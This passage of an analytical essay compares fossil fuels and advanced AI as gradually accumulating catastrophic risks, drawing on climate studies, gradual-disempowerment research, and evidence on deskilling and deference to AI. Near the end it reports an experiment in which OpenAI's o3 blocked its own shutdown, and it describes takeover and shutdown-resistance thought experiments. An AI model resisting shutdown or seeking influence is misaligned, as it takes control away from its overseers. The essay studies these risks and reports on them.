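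Tipping points could make the damage less gradual. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by 160 scientists, concluded that warm-water coral reefs had already passed their tipping point, which it estimated at about 1.2 degrees of warming. The Australian reef scientist Peter Mumby disputed this, citing signs that corals can adapt and that some reefs may survive at 2 degrees. Losing the reefs would be a disaster for the many people who depend on them for food, but it would not by itself approach Bostrom's threshold.

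A collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north would come closer. It would dry out Europe and weaken the African and Asian monsoons, on which a large share of the world's farmers rely. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would occur before 2100. Two studies from 2025 point in different directions:

- Jonathan Baker and colleagues subjected 34 climate models to extreme greenhouse gas levels and floods of fresh water. The currents weakened, but in every model some of the circulation survived.
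- Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that continued beyond 2100. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70 per cent of the runs with high emissions, and in 25 per cent of those with low emissions.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because a circulation can survive in a weak form after its northern part has shut down. The second study suggests that people could commit the world to a shutdown this century and experience most of it in the next, so projections that stop in 2100 would leave out that harm.

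The philosopher Toby Ord's much-quoted estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) is that climate change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Kemp objects that Ord's definition of such a catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is too vague because people disagree about what that potential is. The estimate is also of little use for judging the chance of devastation by Bostrom's threshold. Humanity could lose 15 per cent of its population and recover within a few generations, so someone could accept Ord's figure and still put the chance of devastation many times higher.

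Bostrom does not treat real fossil fuels as a black ball, so his "worse global warming" case assumes a far more sensitive climate. Neither Ord nor Kemp offers a detailed calculation for outcomes in which a billion people die but civilization survives. Present evidence suggests that the warming implied by current policies is unlikely to cause devastation this century, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability.

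### Benefits and substitutes

The benefits of fossil energy affect this judgement in two ways. First, these fuels helped make the world richer, so any climate damage to GDP would reduce it from a level that people might never have reached without them. Second, wealth protects people from the weather. The World Meteorological Organization counted more than 50,000 deaths a year from weather, climate and water disasters in the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 in the 2010s, even though recorded disasters increased. Better forecasts and sturdier buildings saved many lives, and wealth from fossil energy helped pay for them.

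The benefits of burning a tonne of fossil fuel do not offset the danger it adds. Most of the benefits come in the year it is burned, while the warming lasts for centuries, and many of the people who will suffer most from it have used little of the energy. Past benefits are also not a reason to keep using fossil fuels if another source can now supply the same energy.

Renewable sources can increasingly replace fossil fuels in electricity generation. The International Renewable Energy Agency reported in 2025 that 91 per cent of the large renewable power projects completed in 2024 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil alternative. Solar power cost about 90 per cent less than in 2010. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2025 and that emissions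 from the power sector fell by 0.9 per cent.

The effect on total emissions is visible but small. Human CO2 emissions grew by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 per cent in the decade before. Forty economies, which produce about a quarter of fossil emissions, cut theirs significantly while continuing to grow. But new solar and wind power and electric vehicles still offset only about two thirds of the growth in emissions that rising demand would otherwise cause. The UN's latest report, as described by dpa-AFX, found that countries would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 to bring warming back to 1.5 degrees by 2100, but their plans would cut them by at most 15 per cent.

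Cheap substitutes also make it harder to determine what would happen "by default". If a coal company switches to solar panels because they cost less, the default outcome becomes milder without anyone taking an unusual step to prevent disaster. Yet solar power became cheap partly because Germany, China and other countries subsidized it for years, in some cases to protect the climate. Fossil fuels look less dangerous if those subsidies are counted as part of the default. Bostrom's definition is compatible with either choice, since his semi-anarchic world has limited global governance but still has governments that can subsidize solar panels.

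### Applying the checklist

| Point | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ordinary use | Clear | Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy |
| Accumulating or delayed harm | Clear | Warming follows total emissions, and the sea rises for centuries |
| Late detection | Disputed | Scientists predicted the warming long before anyone could detect it |
| Slow or impossible reversal | Clear | The temperature stays high after net zero, and removal is tiny |
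| Incentives to continue | Clear, but weakening | Users gain at once and others bear the cost, though clean power is now often cheaper |
| Catastrophic scale | Disputed | Central estimates fall short of Bostrom's threshold, and the extremes are poorly understood |

The dispute over detection is about whether detecting a harm means predicting it or observing it. Arrhenius described the mechanism in 1896, so fossil fuels do not meet Persson's requirement that a planetary threat be unknown. But the IPCC did not report a human influence on the climate until 1995, when people had already produced more than half of today's cumulative emissions. Voters who wanted to see the damage before paying to prevent it would have had to wait until at least then.

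Catastrophic scale matters more, because a technology has to meet all six points to count as a slow-acting vulnerability, and fossil fuels do not clearly meet this one if the harm has to reach Bostrom's threshold by 2100 under current policies. The case for including them is stronger over several centuries, or in a world that had never developed cheap solar power. Governments do not need to settle this before acting, since 83 million deaths would justify a great deal of prevention even if they would not devastate civilization.

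## Could advanced AI cause catastrophe by gradual accumulation?

AI systems can now hold conversations, write software and carry out some long tasks with little supervision. Writers who fear that such systems could end civilization usually describe an abrupt event. In a well-known thought experiment by Bostrom, people build a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, and tell it to make as many paperclips as it can. The machine takes over the world's resources to do this, and it stops people from switching it off because it could not make paperclips while off.

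Other researchers describe slower routes to catastrophe, in which companies, governments and households keep using AI because it is useful. In one, AI makes society less resilient until a shock destroys it. In another, people gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any shock.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The "decisive" catastrophes in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* are abrupt events that lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Her "accumulative" ones reach the same end through a build-up of smaller disruptions and a final trigger. The two routes differ in three ways:

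| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing limited disruption |
| Spread | Quickly, to almost everything | Through particular groups of connected systems |
| Course | Rapid, with nothing to correct it | Disruptions interact and reduce the capacity to recover |

The hypothesis connects existential risk and AI ethics, two subjects that AI researchers tend to keep apart. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google to speak about existential risk, said in 2023 that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on AI ethics, were different from his and not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that harms such as disinformation and mass surveillance could become existential by acting together.

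### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a thought experiment that she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its risks. By 2040, AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life, and five kinds of trouble have been growing for years:

- Manipulation: AI systems tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as that person responds. Rational public debate becomes nearly impossible.
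- Insecurity: criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories design deadlier germs with AI. Forged messages imitate friends and colleagues convincingly.
- Surveillance and loss of trust: democracies adopt monitoring methods once typical of authoritarian states, and people change their behaviour because someone might be watching.
- Economic instability: automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.
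- Rights infringement: AI systems collect personal data constantly and single people out for scrutiny, with little accountability.

Several of these problems reinforce themselves or each other. Citizens resist surveillance, so governments watch them more closely. Trading programs react to one another and turn small price swings into large ones. An error by one AI system grows as other systems build on its output.

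The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack that hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts cut off essential services, financial markets that were already unstable collapse, and riots follow. After years of forged news, people are too divided and distrustful to restore order together. Faults in AI systems then disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

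This is the same erosion of resilience that left the overspending family unable to pay for a car repair, on the scale of a civilization. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the attack in the scenario blacks out three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. That makes it hard to judge how much the erosion matters, although the earlier disruptions do help to cause the attack, since the criminals' networks have been growing for years. The computer simulations that Kasirzadeh recommends as a next step could show the effect of the erosion more clearly by comparing the same attack in societies with and without these troubles.

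She also answers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She argues that today's world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how a local crisis can disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads, but it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent, because most economies were growing again within two years.

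### Why economies, cultures and states need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over large social systems without a collapse or a hostile machine. People influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because the systems cannot work without human labour and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook, since no society has ever been without it. If AI replaced people in most roles, both kinds would weaken.

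The economy is the clearest example. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody pays them to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US gross domestic product, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. If machines did the work more cheaply, most of that pay would stop going to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers want.

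This could happen without any company intending it. An AI system can work around the clock, its owner can copy it for the price of more computing power, and employers pay no minimum wage or social security for it. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision might lose to a faster rival. Young people who expected a profession to disappear would stop training for it, which would leave employers even more dependent on machines.

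Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If the economy grows twentyfold while people's share of income falls from 100 to 10 per cent, people are twice as rich as before but control only a tenth of spending, so their disempowerment is relative. If their share falls to 2 per cent instead, they have only 40 per cent of their former income. If AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy, some people may be unable to afford food or heating, which is absolute disempowerment.

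Wages could be falsely reassuring about the danger from AI, because they may peak shortly before they collapse. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before machines can do every task.

Culture has had a similar safeguard because ideas and customs need people to pass them on. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage even when the belief was attractive. AI systems that write, select and spread material could keep a harmful belief going without many human followers. They could also produce new versions of it faster than people learn to recognize the danger.

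In a small example from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself Sydney and became volatile and sometimes hostile. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then imitate Sydney with a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the behaviour had spread, partly because models could easily reproduce it.

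States depend on people for taxes, administration and force. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police to carry out orders, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated weapons and surveillance would depend less on both. AI might also draft laws so complicated that citizens could not understand them without its help.

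"Rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or similar sources, give some idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they face less pressure to represent taxpayers. Norway, however, remained a responsive democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. Existing democracies might therefore stay responsive for some time despite income from AI.

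### How trouble in one domain reaches the others

These systems can correct each other. A state can regulate companies, for example, and public opinion can restrain a state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this influence can work equally well in the harmful direction. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. AI companies that grew rich by replacing workers could similarly spend their profits lobbying for fewer limits.

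A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every unemployed citizen a comfortable income. The citizens have enough money for now, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on their work or taxes. A later government could cut the payments, and unemployed citizens could not stop it by striking. If citizens gained more direct control over the state instead, the state would become more exposed to any effects AI had on culture.

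The same incentives also operate everywhere at once. Governments fear falling behind rival countries, and lonely people want company. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that people as a whole could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that sufficient disempowerment could lead to extinction, because people might be unable to secure the resources they need to live. Extinction is a more speculative outcome than the loss of influence. A rich society might keep powerless people comfortable indefinitely, perhaps because its laws still required it. Kulveit and colleagues would still count a permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe, but it would not necessarily meet Bostrom's threshold of deaths or lost GDP.

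### Slow exposure and a sudden catalyst

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a forerunner of this idea in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. As Kulveit and colleagues recount, he expected machine learning to make people better at achieving measurable goals, and warned that the result could be a "slow-rolling catastrophe". For instance, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crime and succeed mainly by discouraging reports. Christiano also expected training to produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that try to expand their own influence, which could come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns.

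Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, expect competition to push companies and governments into giving AI systems more access to money, equipment and critical services. Society may then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which the systems have, or could acquire, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once a catalyst appears. The catalyst might be misalignment, where a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction.

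Stix and colleagues think society would very likely face such a threat eventually. Even if researchers solved misalignment, they could not rule out malfunctions. At best, people could hold the vulnerability in "perennial suspension" through monitoring, emergency plans and limits on access.

Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, but their argument depends on how quickly safety improves. A catalyst with a constant 1 per cent chance of occurring each year has about a 40 per cent chance of occurring within fifty years. If engineers halved the yearly chance every ten years, however, the total risk would never exceed about 18 per cent, however long the state of vulnerability lasted, and a catalyst would not be nearly inevitable. Stix and colleagues also leave human disempowerment out of their study because it is highly uncertain, so their argument supports a slow growth of exposure but not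 the whole of Kulveit's account.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticizes both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's accounts for treating technology as the force that drives history and people largely as onlookers. He also objects that their feedback loops only make matters worse, and he finds no negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it.

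Part of his argument is that people's response to AI will depend on how they interpret the technology as well as on its measurable effects. If depositors think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. In the same way, people who expect AI to take their jobs or freedom may act on this expectation before it comes true.

They may also act together. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organizing. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and people who have lost work or independence because of it.

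He expects the outcome to differ between countries. The European Union has strong traditions of market regulation and worker protection, China's Communist Party can control how companies use AI, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. The "global and permanent" loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to happen despite all these differences. Individuals will differ too. Some will become attached to AI companions, while others will rebel against a system that seems to limit their freedom.

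Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social development caused by people's expectation of extremely advanced AI. It occurs when their reaction becomes strong enough to redirect AI development or government policy, possibly before the technology exists. People's reaction to a predicted AI takeover could then prevent it.

This critique identifies a gap in Kasirzadeh's scenario. In it, automation eliminates nearly two fifths of all jobs in about fifteen years, yet no political movement changes the course of events before the blackouts. Voters have removed governments over far smaller losses. To show that society would gradually collapse, one would need to explain why such a movement would fail.

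This criticism is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider checks and balances at length and explain why they might weaken. They disagree with Jedlička mainly about how much power people who resist would still have. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers' labor. If machines can replace them immediately, the strikers have to rely on votes, public sympathy or force.

The historical examples do not settle this dispute. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that the mills and threshing machines remained. Strong resistance also would not necessarily make society safer, because violent conflict over AI could damage trust and public services, the kind of damage that builds up in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

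Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt interrupted them, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves as they have before, because AI might exceed human abilities. He offers no probabilities and does not claim to have a complete method for predicting the future. His argument implies that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely, but people could still lose control after a struggle.

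### Can institutions adapt?

Earlier machines did not leave most people powerless. Industrialization destroyed some trades, but new ones replaced them, and workers eventually won higher pay and the vote. Given this history, an optimist could expect laws, schools and welfare systems to adjust to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do more complex work. AI might eventually compete with people at nearly every mental task, including new ones. People also won many past reforms because institutions needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If that need disappeared, much of the pressure on institutions to adapt would disappear too.

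*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) goes further and treats adaptation as part of the danger. Once automated systems can allocate resources quickly, an institution may come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. For example, a benefits office might respond sensibly to its latest figures at each step, first letting software recommend decisions, then letting officials approve them in batches, and finally dismissing the officials because they rarely disagreed with the software.

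This is plausible for an office that measures only speed and cost. But institutions also keep slow procedures on purpose, such as court appeals and repeated parliamentary debates on bills. The reply is strongest if AI outperforms people at almost everything. If some important work still needs people, those who do it keep their bargaining power and can use it on behalf of others.

People might also stay in control by owning the machines, but Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital does not secure power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy was powerful at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many of those families remained rich, so the example is better evidence of relative disempowerment than of catastrophe.

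### Do small harms add up?

People repair or recover from many harms before they accumulate. A company fixes a security flaw, a newspaper corrects a false story, and someone who loses one job finds another. In the stock model, a stock grows only while additions exceed removals. Likewise, the accumulative hypothesis holds only if AI damages trust and institutions faster than people can repair them.

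Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route includes temporary recoveries within a general decline, but she and Kulveit's group also give reasons why repair might fall behind the damage. AI can produce deceptive material quickly and cheaply, while people may need years to develop protective habits. The same technology could also harm several systems at once, leaving a court, a newspaper and a bank all in difficulty when each needed help from the others.

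Neither account measures the rates of damage and repair. Kasirzadeh admits that cumulative effects are hard to track and calls for monitoring to detect early warnings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even within military AI, gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it clearly. It also warns that human control could decline so subtly that nobody notices until people have given up their authority. Until researchers agree on what to measure, they cannot tell a long decline from a series of unrelated problems.

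### Would something abrupt come first?

Someone who expects superintelligent AI soon may think that slow decline hardly matters. On this view, if an AI seizes control in five years, nobody will be left to lose influence in twenty, so a limited budget for safety research would be better spent on preventing a takeover.

The order of events matters, but the slower danger is still relevant. If the chance of an abrupt catastrophe were 20 per cent, gradual disempowerment could still happen in the other 80 per cent of cases. Preventing a takeover would not prevent gradual disempowerment either, because it can occur with machines that obey their owners.

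The two dangers can also be stages of one process. In the state of vulnerability that Stix and colleagues describe, people spend years giving AI systems access to important systems. The breakdown that follows may take only hours, so the catastrophe would seem abrupt to someone who looked only at that stage. Limiting what AI systems can access would help against both dangers, while research into AI systems' hidden aims would do less to protect people from losing economic and political influence.

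### Evidence of lost skill

No study yet shows a whole society losing control through AI. The evidence is about individual professions, users and companies, and much of it measures reliance, which may or may not cause harm.

Medicine provides the most direct test of whether people lose skills when they use AI. In a 2025 study, Polish researchers examined colonoscopies done without AI at four centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the introduction to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) calls such evidence only a "signal", because other things may have changed between the two periods.

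A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, the trial showed no significant gain or loss of skill once the AI was removed.

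The Norwegian trial has the advantage of following the same doctors throughout, but it does not rule out a loss as large as the Polish one. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. The trial also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could not detect a loss of skill at finding them.

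The Polish result comes closest of the present evidence to measuring harm, since a missed adenoma can become a cancer. But neither study counted cancers, and patients may still benefit from AI overall. In one randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, AI assistance raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Lost skill matters most when the AI is unavailable or wrong. A hospital that used AI for every examination might see better results for years and discover that its doctors had lost skill only when the system failed.

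### Evidence of deference

People also defer to AI when it is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it.

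The third experiment also measured accuracy and confidence. Without AI, participants got 28 per cent of the answers right. With AI they got 10 per cent right, yet their average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 points. In another version, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Those with AI asked it for help slightly less often and got 17 per cent right, compared with 33 per cent for those without it.

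Participants deferred to the AI even when they had not asked for advice. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the share of declined answers fell from 35 to 1 per cent when no money was at stake. Many search engines and writing programs now show AI suggestions automatically. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave also found in earlier experiments that people who consulted a mistaken AI became less accurate and more confident.

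*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Many AI systems show a step-by-step chain of thought before answering. Users may take this text for genuine reasoning and credit the system with an expert's judgement, even though the text may not reflect how the system reached its answer. The argument is conceptual, and the film experiments did not test it.

These experiments measure deference well, but they provide little evidence of how much harm it causes in ordinary life. Mistakes about film trivia have no serious consequences, and better models answered many of the questions correctly. Following advice that is usually right is sensible, but users who have become more confident are less likely to check it, which is dangerous when it is wrong.

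In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, make moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them. Others asked its permission for everyday decisions.

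Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. But a low rate can still affect many people. ChatGPT, a rival assistant, has more than 800 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week and the rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be 800,000 such conversations weekly.

In conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but one possibility is a change in who sends feedback. Users also rated these cases more favorably than the average conversation, so a company that trained its AI to please people might make the problem worse.

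The study mostly measures the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. It found a few clear cases of actual harm, including some in which people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. It does not count every change as a loss, since someone who uses satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars without losing any control over where to go. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so other researchers should repeat the analysis.

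Adoption figures measure only reliance on AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of US firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to a Census Bureau survey. A bakery that uses AI to write advertisements counts as a user, but it has not handed any important decision over to AI.

Anthropic's figures are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The figure shows a rapid transfer of tasks at one unusual company, but not that the research became worse or that staff could no longer overrule Claude.

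### Does "gradual" still mean decades?

Gradual disempowerment could still happen quickly. Kulveit and colleagues use the term for a process that involves no sudden jump in AI's abilities or coordinated seizure of power, but they note that societies can change radically within years. Kasirzadeh's diagram has no units on its time axis, but in her scenario automation begins to destabilize the economy in the late 2020s and the collapse comes in 2040.

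Some forecasts give even shorter timescales. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote in 2024 that he saw a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the decade after. This is one person's judgement, but it shows that a forecaster can call a process gradual and still expect it to take about ten years.

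In the 2026 figures, Claude's share of research leadership at Anthropic rose by at least 25 percentage points in six months, while the share of US firms using AI rose by 4 points in eight months. At that pace, it would take nearly five years for half of US firms to use AI, and longer for many of them to let it make important decisions. Adoption could speed up as the systems improve, or slow down if it meets the kind of resistance Jedlička expects.

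Ten years would be long enough for people to see the change happening but would leave little time to respond. If AI took over most paid work in eight years, citizens of a country that votes every four years would have only two or three elections in which to act before they lost most of their economic bargaining power.

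## How far does the comparison between fossil fuels and AI hold?

Several writers have compared AI to fossil fuels or the warming they cause, for different reasons. The political scientist Katzenstein (2025), in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that both global warming and AI combine risks that experts can calculate with uncertainties that nobody can. He also argues that people do not act on nature or technology from outside. People who burn coal live in the climate they are changing, and people who build AI will speak a language that AI has helped to change.

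*Planet in Peril* (Bess, 2022) lists fossil fuels, AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics as humanity's four greatest challenges. In his view, all four involve technologies that can do great good as well as great harm, and only a worldwide response can deal with them. His grouping does not require the harms to work in the same way, and a hydrogen bomb clearly causes harm differently from burning coal.

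The closest comparison between fossil fuels and AI is in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She likens AI's accumulative route to catastrophe to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly. She also likens it to the growth of nuclear arsenals, where each new weapon slightly raises the risk of war. She uses both comparisons to argue that an existential danger need not start with a dramatic event.

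In a footnote she quotes Toby Ord's contrast between nuclear weapons and climate change. Nuclear weapons came from a sudden breakthrough, a handful of powerful actors control them, and they pose a small risk of abrupt catastrophe. Climate change comes from everyone's small choices, and Ord thinks some level of catastrophe is certain, so the main question is how bad it will be. AI fits neither description neatly. A few companies lead its development, hundreds of millions of people use it, and nobody knows whether its slow harms will add up to a catastrophe.

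The analogy with greenhouse gases makes the accumulative route easier to picture, but it is not evidence that AI will follow it. Scientists know that small emissions add up because they have measured CO2 in the air since 1958.

### The two technologies on the checklist

| Point | Fossil fuels | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ordinary use | Clear | Clear, and growing fast |
| Accumulating or delayed harm | Clear | Plausible, but nobody has measured a growing stock |
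| Late detection | Disputed | Likely for lost skills and influence, less so for accidents |
| Slow or impossible reversal | Clear | Unclear: people can switch systems off but may have lost the means to replace them |
| Incentives to continue | Clear, but weakening | Clear, and strengthening |
| Catastrophic scale | Disputed | Unknown |

The incentive to burn coal weakens as solar power gets cheaper, while the incentive to hand work to AI grows as AI improves. The checklist's rows on accumulation and reversal need more argument, as do three differences it leaves out: how few companies make the technology, how quickly harm could build up, and whether the technology can resist correction.

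### Does AI harm have a stock?

A tonne of CO2 warms the planet by the same amount whatever its source, so scientists can add all CO2 emissions together. AI harms can't be added up this way because they have no common unit. A forged video may mislead ten thousand voters and be forgotten in a month, while a benefits office that has dismissed everyone able to review a case may need years to recover.

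Katzenstein reports that the computing power used to develop AI models grew 300,000-fold in less than a decade, and that world spending on AI rose from 3 billion dollars around 2010 to 80 billion in 2021. Like coal sales, these figures measure activity. They would be a good guide to the harm if anyone knew how much harm each unit of computing power or spending did.

AI does add to one stock that scientists measure, CO2. Katzenstein cites an International Energy Agency estimate that building ChatGPT into the 9 billion web searches made daily would use another 10 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If each kilowatt-hour emitted 0.4 kilograms of CO2, that would add 4 million tonnes a year, or about 0.01 per cent of fossil emissions. Data centres as a whole use far more electricity, and their demand is rising quickly, but AI may also save energy elsewhere, for example by running heating systems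 better. In any case, these emissions measure only damage to the climate and can't be used to judge AI's effects on trust, skills or political influence.

Forecasters sometimes offer probabilities instead. Katzenstein cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who put the chance of catastrophic harm at about 70 per cent, and objects that such figures present the unknowable as calculable. The objection is slightly overstated, since a person can be very unsure and still learn something by committing to a number. But such a figure is an opinion and cannot replace the CO2 record, which shows every year whether the amount of CO2 in the atmosphere has grown.

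Katzenstein is nearly as sceptical about climate figures. He quotes the climate researcher Glen Peters, who says that carbon budgets are uncertain and that no "magic number" describes the task. But Peters is discussing the size of a quantity that everyone measures in tonnes, whereas researchers have not yet agreed on what to count for AI.

### Few producers, fast growth

AI development is more concentrated than the burning of fossil fuels. According to Katzenstein, the United States accounted for half of world spending on AI in 2021 and China for a quarter. The same two countries produce a little under half of fossil CO2 emissions. An agreement between the two would therefore cover most of the AI industry. The number of companies developing the most advanced AI is also closer to the twenty or so that made most CFCs than to the thousands that sell coal, oil and gas.

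Control of AI is less concentrated once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy and run the model. Nielsen expects projects with little or no funding, some of them anonymous, to do substantial harm. Fossil fuels have no equivalent, because they cannot be copied.

Harm from AI could also build up faster. In the stock model, adding 10 units a year took the persistent substance from a tenth of the danger level to the full level in about 33 years. If people instead add 1 unit in the first year and double the addition each year, the stock passes a tenth of the danger level, 30 units, in year 5 and the full 300 in year 9. Someone who detects the problem at a tenth of the danger level then has about four years to respond instead of 33.

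It is unknown whether AI harm grows this way. Fossil emissions have risen by only about 70 per cent since 1990, whereas a 300,000-fold increase in computing power is about eighteen doublings. But a model trained with twice as much computing power does not necessarily do twice as much harm. The doublings also cannot continue indefinitely. Katzenstein notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has warned that an energy shortage may soon limit AI's growth.

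### Undoing the harm

In one respect AI is much easier to reverse than fossil fuels. The CO2 from coal plants stays in the air for centuries after a country closes them, whereas an AI system produces nothing more once a company switches it off, and it leaves no residue in the air or the sea.

When an AI system is switched off, people may no longer be able to do its work. Suppose a port has let AI schedule its ships and cranes for fifteen years. The planners have retired, the college course that trained them has closed, and ships now arrive too close together for anyone to manage by hand. The port could switch the system off immediately, but it could not then unload its ships. Training new planners might take five years, which is a long time for a port but far less than an ice sheet would need to regrow.

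Recovery also requires people who want it and have the power to insist on it. The sea responds to emissions whoever is in government. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, the people with most reason to demand a reversal would have lost their bargaining power. Reversal is also harder once a developer has published a model's weights, because it cannot recall every copy.

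Coal companies can resist a decision to stop burning coal, but with AI, the technology itself might resist a decision to stop using it. The usual theoretical reason is that almost any goal gives a system grounds to keep itself running and to acquire resources. Kasirzadeh calls this instrumental convergence, and it is the idea behind Bostrom's paperclip machine.

Experiments have produced some evidence of a much milder kind. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave several models a series of simple maths problems and told them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 blocked the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when its instructions explicitly said to allow it. The model may have done this only because training had rewarded it for finishing tasks, but an engineer trying to switch it off would face the same obstacle whatever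 the cause.

Unlike fossil fuels, AI systems can act, so they could speed up the repair of the damage they cause. An AI system might spot a forged document, tutor a trainee or warn a hospital that its doctors' skills were slipping. But AI could also obstruct repair, and the fossil-fuel comparison doesn't show which is more likely.

### Two of Bostrom's types at once

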